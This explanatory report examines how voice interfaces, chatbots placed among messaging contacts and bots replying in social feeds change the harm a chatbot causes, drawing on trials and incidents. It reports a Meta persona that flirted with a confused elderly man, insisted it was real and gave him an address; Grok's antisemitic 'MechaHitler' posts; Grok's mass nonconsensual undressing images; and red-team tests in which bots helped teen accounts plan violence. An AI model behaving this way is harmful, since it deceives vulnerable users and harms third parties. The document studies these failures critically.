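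A developer could easily test this by keeping spoken replies short and instructing the model to give medical advice first when a user mentions a head injury. If the omissions disappeared, it could fix the problem without making spoken replies longer.

### Four weeks of typing or speaking

Voice could also harm people slowly by making them emotionally dependent, or so reliant on a chatbot for comfort that being without it is distressing. The four-week trial in which people disclosed more when typing than when speaking mainly studied such outcomes. It measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use (signs of compulsive or unhealthy use).

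The researchers randomly assigned each participant an interface (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation. Some people received a personal topic each day, such as their most treasured memory, some received a practical one, such as budgeting, and the rest could talk about anything. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

The latest version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports no significant effect of interface or conversation type on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Those who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, also tended to score higher on dependence and problematic use.

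*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* summarises an earlier analysis of the same trial that was more favourable to voice. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, the earlier analysis found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, and showed less problematic use. With longer use, however, people with the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than text users.

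The adjustment for time makes that comparison hard to trust. People in the voice groups spent longer with the chatbot, probably in part because of the interface. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most text users, while someone who spoke for six minutes was about average for voice. Comparing them means comparing different kinds of people, which undoes part of the random assignment. Measuring the effect of giving people a voice interface instead of text requires comparing the groups as the researchers assigned them, without adjusting for time.

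Voice may have an effect even though the trial found no significant one. With roughly 330 people per interface, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. People in the voice groups could also type to ChatGPT, because the researchers couldn't switch typing off, and this would have made the groups more alike. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and fewer than half finished, so any harm that made people quit would be missing from the results. They first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, too late to catch any change in the first few days.

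Participants were less lonely and socialised less at the end of the four weeks than at the start. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. A university term or bad weather could have had the same effects.

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) did include such a group in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, though their chatbot used only text. For two weeks, 296 new university students texted with a chatbot, texted with another student or wrote a short journal entry. Texting with the chatbot did not bring the same psychological benefits as texting with another student. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the chatbot did appear to ease negative moods, and the study doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier. The journal group was needed to separate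 those two findings.

### Time spent talking

Heavier use was linked to worse outcomes in the four-week trial, but this does not show that the extra use caused them, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily five minutes. For example, a man whose marriage is ending may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes the links between daily use and outcomes as correlations rather than causal effects.

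The tenth of participants who used the chatbot most were most often in the condition with the engaging voice and no set topic, so voice might still do harm by keeping people talking. The comparison between the assigned groups would include that harm along with the voice's other effects, and it showed no significant difference on average. Any such harm was therefore small, or confined to so few people that it hardly changed the average.

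Data from ordinary ChatGPT use gives some reason to look for those few people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* used a language model to search 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024 for 25 signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. Most signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in typed ones.

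The large gap in ordinary use probably comes mostly from who chooses voice and what they want to talk about. Other results from the same project weaken the case that speaking draws out emotion. The signs were slightly more common in Standard Voice Mode than in Advanced Voice Mode, even though the model in Standard Voice Mode received only a transcript. The researchers suggest that people were still getting used to the newer mode. In the four-week trial, which assigned interfaces at random, the chatbot's messages showed more of these signs in text than in either voice. The trial isn't fully comparable with ordinary use, because its voices had special system prompts and many of its topics were fixed. Whatever the cause of the gap, a developer that already runs a voice product should give emotional conversations several times as much weight in its forecasts for voice as in those for text.

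The researchers also followed people who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode on any day during the study. About 6,000 of them held most of their conversations in English. Even in this group, most people showed most of the signs rarely, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The tenth of users who showed each sign most often did so regularly, and a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. In a survey, heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority did.

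Over the following weeks, most heavy users' conversations changed little. A small group became more emotional and another became less so. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or events in the users' lives had caused these changes.

An average across users hides the few who depend heavily on a voice interface. Suppose that a tenth of users show some sign of dependence in half of their conversations and everyone else shows it in 1% (these figures are invented). The average is then about 6%, which is far from the rate for either group. A tester who sampled voice conversations at random would see only occasional emotional moments. To find the people who rely on the product every day, the tester would have to group the conversations by user and follow those users for weeks.

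## Chatbots that appear among a person's messaging contacts

A company can reach people who never looked for a chatbot by adding one to the app where they already message their friends. Meta has added an assistant called Meta AI and thousands of AI characters to WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and Snapchat has a chatbot called My AI. People mostly type to these bots and read the answers, so the answers could be the same as ChatGPT's. But placing a chatbot among a person's contacts may change who reads its answers and who readers think wrote them.

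### What a contact list adds

Someone who opens ChatGPT has gone to a website or installed an app, and probably knows what it is for. A chatbot among a person's messaging contacts has a name, a picture and message bubbles like everyone else in the list, and the user may not have added it. In the Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, argues that a bot seems more human in direct messages because people have learned to treat them as personal. This is her informed opinion, not an experimental result.

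The conversation also has no natural end. A ChatGPT user can open a new chat for each subject, but a contact usually has one thread that lasts as long as the account. According to the *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, Snapchat's owner, Snap, keeps what people type to My AI until they delete it or close their account. Snap also gives the model short summaries of earlier conversations.

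A chatbot contact could also message a person first, as friends do, and companies have a commercial reason to want this. In April 2026, Snap announced AI Sponsored Snaps, which let brands put their own AI agents in Chat, the part of Snapchat where people message one another (Snap, 2026).

These chatbots have a very large potential audience. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026. Snapchat had 956 million monthly users and 483 million daily users in the first quarter, according to PPC Land. These figures are upper limits on the number of chatbot users, since Snap counts anyone who logs in and opens the app, whether or not they ever write to My AI (*First quarter revenue increased 12% year-over-year to $1,529 million*). By comparison, Meta's AI agent Muse, which launched in August 2026 and requires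 people to set up an account, had just over 10 million accounts in the US and Canada by late October.

### How Snap launched My AI

Snap began considering a chatbot in January 2023 and launched My AI on 27 February for paying subscribers to Snapchat+. On 19 April it gave the bot to every user in the UK. People who didn't subscribe could not remove it from the top of their chat feed.

Snap sometimes gives new features to subscribers first, to see how its keenest users respond. Judging by the ICO's figures, the subscribers who got My AI first were probably a poor sample of its later audience. While only subscribers had the bot, people aged 13 to 17 made up about 35.5% of its daily UK users. In April, when Snap opened it to everyone, they made up about 13% of its monthly users, which is close to their share of Snapchat's daily UK users (14.5% in 2024). The comparison is rough because it mixes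 daily and monthly counts, but a developer who estimated p or h from the subscribers would have studied a much younger group than the eventual audience.

My AI also shows how much a product can add to a model. Snap used OpenAI's technology through the API. When a user sent a message, Snap added some of their earlier messages, the summaries, an age group, a rough location, any personality the user had written for the bot, and its own instructions. Snap then checked the model's reply against a list of terms and replaced the reply with an error message if it found a match. If the user seemed to want to buy something, Microsoft supplied an advertisement to include in the reply. A test that sent only the user's message to OpenAI's model would have missed all these steps.

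UK law requires companies to assess the risks before they start a high-risk use of personal data. Snap dated its first assessment three days before the launch. The first four versions gave one-word risk ratings without reasons, and each recorded that Snap had "accepted" a "high" remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17. Snap later told the ICO that it had meant "medium" and that nobody had noticed the mistake. The ICO accepted this explanation, which a senior executive supported in a signed witness statement.

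In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not assessed the risks properly. Snap produced a fifth version of its risk assessment on 22 November, almost nine months after the launch. In May 2024 the ICO concluded that this version complied with the law, and it took no enforcement action. The ICO (2024) called the case a "warning shot for industry".

The decision covers data protection paperwork and does not certify that My AI's replies were safe. The ICO also declined to endorse Snap's prediction that people would, if anything, be "more tentative" about what they told My AI than about what they typed into ordinary search services. Snap's documents make the prediction look doubtful. One from April 2023 called the bot an "AI best friend", and the fifth assessment listed the risk that teenagers would tell it too much or rely on it for emotional support.

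In the US, the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) announced that the commission had referred a complaint to the Justice Department about My AI's alleged harm to young users, but it did not describe the harm. Snap said the FTC "lacks concrete evidence", according to Reuters' *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot* (2025). Commissioner Ferguson objected to the referral in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) and called the meeting that approved it "farcical". The referral is therefore weak evidence about what My AI said to users.

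### Big sis Billie

The best-documented case of serious harm involves a Messenger character called "Big sis Billie". Meta introduced Billie in 2023 as one of 28 AI characters. The character had the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner and acted like a supportive older sister. Meta deleted the characters within a year but kept a version of Billie on Messenger with a different woman's picture.

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey. A stroke in 2017 had left him unable to concentrate well enough to cook, and by early 2025 he was often confused and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening. Apart from seeing his family, he socialised mainly on Facebook, where he stayed up late messaging friends in Thailand.

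Horwitz could not find out how Wongbandue came across Billie. The transcript begins with him typing the letter "T", apparently by accident. The bot replied and was soon flirting. He called it his sister, told it about his stroke and said he was confused. He never asked for romantic role play, but the bot told him it had feelings for him beyond sisterly love. When he suggested slowing down until they had met, it proposed coming to see him, and he offered to visit instead.

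He asked several times whether Billie was real, and the bot answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him a street address in New York, an apartment number and a door code.

A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but the bot's first few messages pushed it out of view. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared beside the profile picture. The conversation sat at the top of his inbox, just above his chats with family and friends.

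On the evening of 25 March 2025, Wongbandue set off for the train to New York with a suitcase, although his family had spent the day trying to stop him. He fell near a university car park in the dark and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support.

Wongbandue's daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the bot had not claimed to be real. That is plausible, since he had asked about it so often. The case also suggests a limit to disclosure rules. New York, for example, requires companion bots to tell people that they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Wongbandue's chat already had a notice at the start, but the bot contradicted it when he asked whether it was real.

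### What tests would have caught

A test of the underlying model would probably have missed Billie's replies. Without Meta's persona, the model would be unlikely to respond to a message that says only "T" by flirting, or to invite the user to an apartment, so this is a response difference.

An ordinary persona test would have revealed this behaviour. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Billie and other Meta characters. Although the reporter did not pose as a confused 76-year-old man, the characters routinely offered themselves as love interests, often suggested meeting in person unprompted, and assured the reporter that they were real. Billie proposed a date at an actual rooftop bar.

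The difference in inputs mattered less in this case. Few test sets would include a stray letter followed by garbled messages from someone who mentions a stroke, and a tester would need such messages to find out whether the bot becomes more careful with a vulnerable person. Billie did not become more careful, but it behaved much the same way with a lucid reporter, so the unusual inputs did not cause the dangerous replies.

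The consequences differed greatly, and neither test would have measured that difference. A reporter who gets a door code from a chatbot writes it down, but Wongbandue packed a suitcase to make the trip. Putting Billie in Messenger may have made this more likely, because a lonely man with failing judgement already spent his nights there, though nobody can say whether he would have believed the bot in a separate app. Testers only needed to recognise that a bot that claims to be human and gives out an address could lead someone to go there, without having to predict his fall.

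### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Better tests would not have prevented such replies if Meta considered them acceptable. Reuters obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots (Reuters account carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, according to the document.

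The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and gave sample lines, but forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a bot to tell someone that healing crystals are a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer, because no policy required information to be accurate. They did not prohibit bots from claiming to be people or proposing to meet.

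This is a strong alternative to the explanation that the tests were unrealistic. A grader who applied these standards would have passed a romantic chat with a 14-year-old even in a realistic test. Internal documents filed in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general also support this explanation. According to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, the documents indicate that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff had warned that the companions could engage in sexual interactions. If so, Meta already had the information that a better test would have provided.

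The explanation fits Wongbandue's case less well. Meta's rules permitted romantic role play with adults but didn't cover chatbots claiming to be human or inviting users to meet. The company may not have minded these behaviours, or nobody may have thought of them. If nobody had, an hour of chatting with Billie could have revealed the gap.

Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it in August 2025, the company removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children, which its spokesman Andy Stone called "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Stone also admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta kept the provisions on false information and on romance with adults, and did not release the revised document. It declined to comment on Wongbandue's death.

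*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta later added rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots. In August 2026, Meta agreed to take steps to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram, as part of an $18 billion settlement with 48 states over social media and teenagers' mental health. If Meta succeeds, fewer children will find a chatbot in their inbox there. The change would not help confused adults, who have also attracted attention. In July 2026, Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) cited the Reuters story in letters to chatbot companies about older users.

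### Tests with teenage accounts

Outside organisations have shown that a fake account is often enough to expose bad chatbot behaviour. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media for families, tested Meta AI in Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook using accounts registered to teenagers. It called the system's self-harm detection "fundamentally broken", saying it failed even when testers said outright that they were harming themselves.

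In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a test that used accounts for 13-year-olds to ask ten chatbots for help planning violence. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten helped, and that Meta AI and Perplexity did so in virtually every exchange. Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* reports that My AI was among the bots that often mixed crisis resources with harmful detail. Perplexity is a search assistant with its own app, so being a messaging contact can't explain why the worst performers did worse than the rest.

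Meta knew how to run such tests. WIRED found that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project called "Cannes" had posed as under-18s to question ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI without their owners' knowledge. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* reports that they sent prompts and images and logged the replies in spreadsheets. Meta calls this routine safety work. One round, in August 2025, had more than 45,000 prompts on subjects such as suicide, sex and drugs, according to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*. Reuters published its investigation that same month. The project doesn't show how thoroughly Meta tested its own characters, but Meta could not convincingly blame any gaps in that testing on a lack of money or method.

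### Comparing a contact with a separate app

To isolate the effect of the contact list, researchers would have to give people the same chatbot, with the same persona and memory, and randomly assign whether it appears among their contacts or in a separate app. Outside researchers can't easily run this experiment with Meta's products. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both their consumer products and their APIs, but could test Meta AI only through its consumer product because Meta offered no public API at the time.

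Field reports are weak evidence of whether people confide more in a chatbot that appears among their friends. Smith (2025) describes interviews with four contract workers who reviewed conversations for Meta and other companies. The workers said they saw unredacted personal data, such as names and phone numbers, more often in Meta's projects. The chatbot's place among users' friends may explain this, but other companies may also remove more names before reviewers see the conversations, and their users may differ from Meta's in many other ways.

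Wongbandue's death shows that a chatbot in a contact list can draw a vulnerable person into danger, but not how often this happens. Horwitz does not report how many people talked to Billie, and most of Meta's 3.64 billion daily users presumably never did. A developer could still act on a single case, because a rule against chatbots claiming to be human has little downside, even if only a handful of users would ever have believed the claim.

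## Chatbots that reply in a social feed

The chat with Billie was private, and it endangered the man using it. A chatbot that replies in a social feed can also harm people who have never written to it. The clearest example is xAI's Grok, which has its own account on X. Anyone can summon it by writing "@grok" in a reply to someone else's post, and its answer appears in the thread, where others can read it.

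### What a feed adds

Suppose a woman posts a holiday photograph, two of her followers argue about it, and a stranger adds "@grok who's right?" To answer, the model needs the photograph, the caption and the argument, so much of its input comes from people who weren't addressing it, some of whom may be hostile. A tester has to write whole threads to reproduce this, because x in the formula for expected harm is now the thread rather than one message.

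The replies can differ too, since the account on X has its own instructions. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* describes tests of the mobile app, the website and the X account, using test accounts for ages 13 to 17. The testers found that the X account allowed more stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories than the app, and that its replies were shorter and less empathetic. These are the testers' judgements rather than measured rates, but they suggest that responses differ between one company's products.

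The consequences differ most. The woman in the photograph did not agree to take part, and she can't end the conversation by closing a window. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found that half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, while the posts at the top of those threads had a median of 39,304. Even so small an audience may well include the woman and her friends.

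A feed, unlike a private chat, also lets people see which requests worked for others and repeat them under other photographs. The frequency of each input (p in the formula) then depends on the bot's earlier replies, so a rate that a developer measured last month may be far too low this week.

### How people use Grok in public threads

Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts that called on Grok in the last week of August 2025. They also collected 41,735 English-language interactions between August and November and had a language model assign Grok one of ten roles in each. Grok's role was to provide information in 34.6% of them. In another 42.8% it took part in a dispute, as one side's advocate (19.4%), a user's opponent (12.2%) or the judge of who was right (11.2%).

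Mei and colleagues assigned Grok one main role per interaction. That role was adviser in only 0.6% of interactions, although 12.8% involved some request for an opinion or advice. Still, they found little of the self-disclosure and emotional dependence that researchers have found in private chats. Tests that simulate conversations with lonely or distressed users would therefore cover little of what Grok receives on X. Better tests would include quarrels in which each side wants the bot's support.

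*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found a similar pattern in an earlier sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, of which 79.8% began with a reply in an existing thread. Users asked for information in 36.6% of prompts, checked a claim in 17.8%, debated in 12.5% and joked in 9.9%. Only 0.4% of prompts were harassment.

Even when people ask a chatbot to check a claim, they may be doing so to argue a point. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 posts from January and February 2026 that asked Grok something like "is this true?" A language model classed 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. When Grok gave a verdict of true or false, it judged 51.4% of the questioned posts true and the rest false.

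It is harder to establish whether those verdicts are right. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of ratings. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so Grok's low agreement rate may have more to do with how hard the posts were to rate than with Grok itself.

Calling on a bot to correct someone can also reduce personal attacks. In *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, Caramancion (2026) followed 100 corrections of false claims, some made by people who corrected the poster themselves and the rest by people who called on Grok. Within 24 hours, 72% of the direct corrections drew a personal attack, while none of the Grok corrections did. The method was not randomly assigned, so people may have used Grok in calmer threads, but that tendency would have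 to be very strong to explain the whole gap.

Some users try to provoke the bot. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, ran a toxicity classifier over 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025. It flagged 366 (0.09%) of Grok's replies. In most of the cases they describe, a user had asked for a foul-mouthed persona or Grok had copied the user's own swearing. In one, Grok complied when a user asked for a message of sympathy about floods in Nepal in the style of Snoop Dogg, with curse words.

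The true rate is probably higher, because X may have deleted the worst replies before the researchers collected them. The classifier found no threats and no attacks on identity groups, although the collection period includes the day in July when Grok praised Hitler. A low average over seven months therefore doesn't rule out a few hours of very bad replies.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

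On 8 July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", endorsed antisemitic conspiracy theories and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and sexually assaulting him, according to Jewish Insider. It also mocked an account for having a surname that is often Jewish. xAI switched off the bot's replies that day and later apologised.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation. Late on 7 July, an update to the software that prepares posts for the model added a set of old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. They stayed in place for 16 hours. xAI then ran experiments and identified three of the instructions as responsible for the behaviour. These were to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep things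 engaging. Following them, Grok replied to hateful posts with more hateful content.

xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress that the fault lay in "the bot's integration layer on X". The company had not altered the model, she wrote, and other services that used it were unaffected.

If that is right, a test of the underlying model would have produced the same score on 7 July and 8 July. Testing the finished bot before launch would not have caught the problem, because the instructions changed later. xAI needed to rerun its tests whenever it changed the instructions. Those tests also needed to include hostile threads, because an instruction to match the tone of a post is harmless when the post is friendly.

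xAI said that it already tested the complete bot, system prompt included, against the range of people who use X. Either the update bypassed those tests or they contained too few extremist threads. The first seems likelier, since xAI called the change unintended. It later tested the repaired bot on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong.

This explanation may be only partly right, since xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a bug. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also deliberately changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. According to Engadget, some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, which copying a user's tone can't explain.

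The instructions xAI blamed don't mention Hitler or Jews, so that content must have come from the model. Members of the House similarly suggested in their letter to Musk that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's training as well as weak moderation. Testers could have looked for this weakness outside X by giving the model blunt instructions and a thread full of abuse. They would have learned very little about it from the bare model's answers to polite questions.

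### Altered photographs of real people

In the second incident, users asked Grok's X account to undress people in photographs. These requests began in about June or July 2025, according to Common Sense Media. TechSpot reports that xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" intended for adult content in August. The requests multiplied in late December. A user would reply to a woman's photograph with something like "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture in the thread.

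On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that, and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

Not all of these were sexualised. Three groups used samples to estimate the share that were. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports the results from one of them, the European nonprofit AI Forensics.

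| Estimate by | Images examined | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | about 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

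The Center for Countering Digital Hate randomly sampled 20,000 images from about 4.6 million. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 as sexualised and identified 101 sexualised images of children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling these counts up to all 4.6 million gives about 3 million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children.

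With a sample that large, sampling error on the 3 million estimate is only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children rests on 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification is a bigger problem, because the centre counted anyone in underwear or swimwear and did not examine the original photographs, the prompts or whether the person had consented, according to Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images*. Some of the 3 million will have been jokes like Musk's, or swimwear pictures that nobody had altered against the subject's wishes, so the number of victims is unknown.

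In a statement at the start of January, quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 8 January, X limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, it said it would no longer let anyone prompt the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

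The new block was incomplete. On 15 January, Common Sense Media's testers could still produce revealing deepfakes fairly easily with a free account. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X had not extended the restrictions to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

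Regulators were still dealing with the case at the end of the year. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened an investigation in January and published an update in October (Ofcom, 2026). An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December, while the European Commission's investigation of X over Grok remained open, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

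### What the feed caused

A laboratory test could have shown that Grok would make the kind of images that flooded the feed, because the standalone app could make them too. A tester could have uploaded a photograph of a clothed colleague, with the colleague's permission, and asked Grok to put her in a bikini. That test takes a minute and needs no thread, audience or knowledge of how people behave on X. By late December, users had also been showing in public for about six months that the request worked.

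xAI either didn't run a basic misuse test or didn't act on the result. Spicy Mode shows that the company was willing to produce sexual images, though an adult mode need not let people undress strangers. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which would make either failure less surprising. As with Meta's rules on romantic chats with children, a more realistic test would not have helped if the company was willing to accept the results.

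The feed made the harm worse. An app user has to find and upload a photograph of someone, whereas on X the targets' photographs were already in the feed. The Guardian describes a sample of about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of which were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. Some of these requests were replies to women's self-portraits. The altered picture then appeared where the woman and people who knew her could see it. Users also coached one another on wording prompts.

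The feed's contribution to the scale is less certain. The 14-fold jump followed a post in which Musk demonstrated the trick to millions of people, and a private app has no equivalent. However, nobody outside the company can count the images people made privately in the app, so part of the apparent difference between the feed and the app may be that researchers could see only the feed.

Imitation of Musk can't account for all of the growth on X either. In the sample that Mei and colleagues took between August and November, only 0.1% of Grok's posts contained any media. Grok was then posting about 13,000 replies an hour, which implies roughly 300 images a day. In the nine days before Musk's post, it averaged almost 35,000 images a day. The daily number of images had therefore already grown about a hundredfold, perhaps because a change to the product made editing photographs easier or because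 users were copying less famous people.

The missing safeguard affects q in the formula, the chance that Grok complies with a request to undress someone in a picture. The feed raised p, the number of such requests, and h, the harm from each picture. In the spring of 2025, when Bobek and colleagues classed 0.4% of prompts as harassment, nobody could have forecast millions of images. But xAI could have decided against releasing the feature without that forecast, because a model that will undress a stranger on request is unacceptable at almost any volume.

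X's restrictions affected different parts of the formula. Charging for image creation reduced the number of requests but didn't make Grok less likely to comply with the rest. The block on revealing clothing did make it less likely to comply, but only on X. The same block in the app and on the website would have protected people whose photographs a user had saved from elsewhere, whether or not the result appeared in a feed.

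## From a model's answer to what happens to the user

An altered photograph can hurt its subject as soon as it appears in a thread, but advice causes harm only when somebody acts on it or fails to act when they should. Most safety tests grade only the advice, so they estimate h, the harm that follows a reply, without observing what happens after the reply.

A man who has bumped his head may skim past a model's advice to see a doctor, or read it and not go. A grader who has only the transcript can't tell whether he did either. If he didn't mention that he takes blood thinners, that would change the model's input rather than what he does with its reply. Supporting the premise that consequences differ therefore requires cases where the same reply leads to different outcomes.

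### A randomised study of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what they would do. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

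The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
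| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants with a model named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the participants with a model succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. Participants with a model were right about the course of action in less than 44.2% of cases, and the difference from the control group was not statistically significant.

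What a user decides to do affects their health more directly than whether they identify the condition, since someone who calls an ambulance for a bleed on the brain gets treatment even if they can't name it. Participants who used a model made no detectably better or worse decisions about what to do than those who used a search engine, although two of the three models made better choices alone than any group of participants did.

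### Where the information went missing

On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they saw the whole scenario, but in 69% when a participant described it. Much of this drop came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, and in 16 of them the first message contained only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

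*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a tidy test case and what a patient actually says the preformulation gap. Doctors close it by asking questions. In a classic outpatient study cited in the paper, the referral letter and the patient's own account were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. The problem also arises in finance. MIT Sloan reports that a model gave better advice when the prompt spelled out assumptions about retirement age, spending and risk, which ordinary people rarely do.

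The models caused some of the loss. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The rest of the loss happened after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

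The scoring exaggerates this loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours whoever lists more. Someone who picks one of two suggestions at random will drop the right one half the time, even if they understood the reply. Comparing choices of a course of action is fairer because models and people both had to choose exactly one. The gap there was much smaller (an average of 56.3% for models against about 43% for people).

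Even so, some participants had a relevant condition on the screen and didn't use it, which is direct evidence that a good reply can fail to help the user. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, which would bring out some of the symptoms participants left out. It is less clear that newer models would help people choose better among the suggestions.

### Whether cheaper tests predicted the result

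Bean and colleagues also checked whether a developer could have foreseen these results without recruiting participants. They scored the models on 236 relevant questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same condition. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

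The researchers then replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients did considerably better than people, choosing the right course of action in 57.3% of cases and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

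The simulated patients gave a forecast that was too optimistic and barely showed which scenarios were dangerous. For GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, people scored only about 3 points higher, and scores for naming conditions showed no relationship. These estimates are rough because each model was tested on only ten scenarios.

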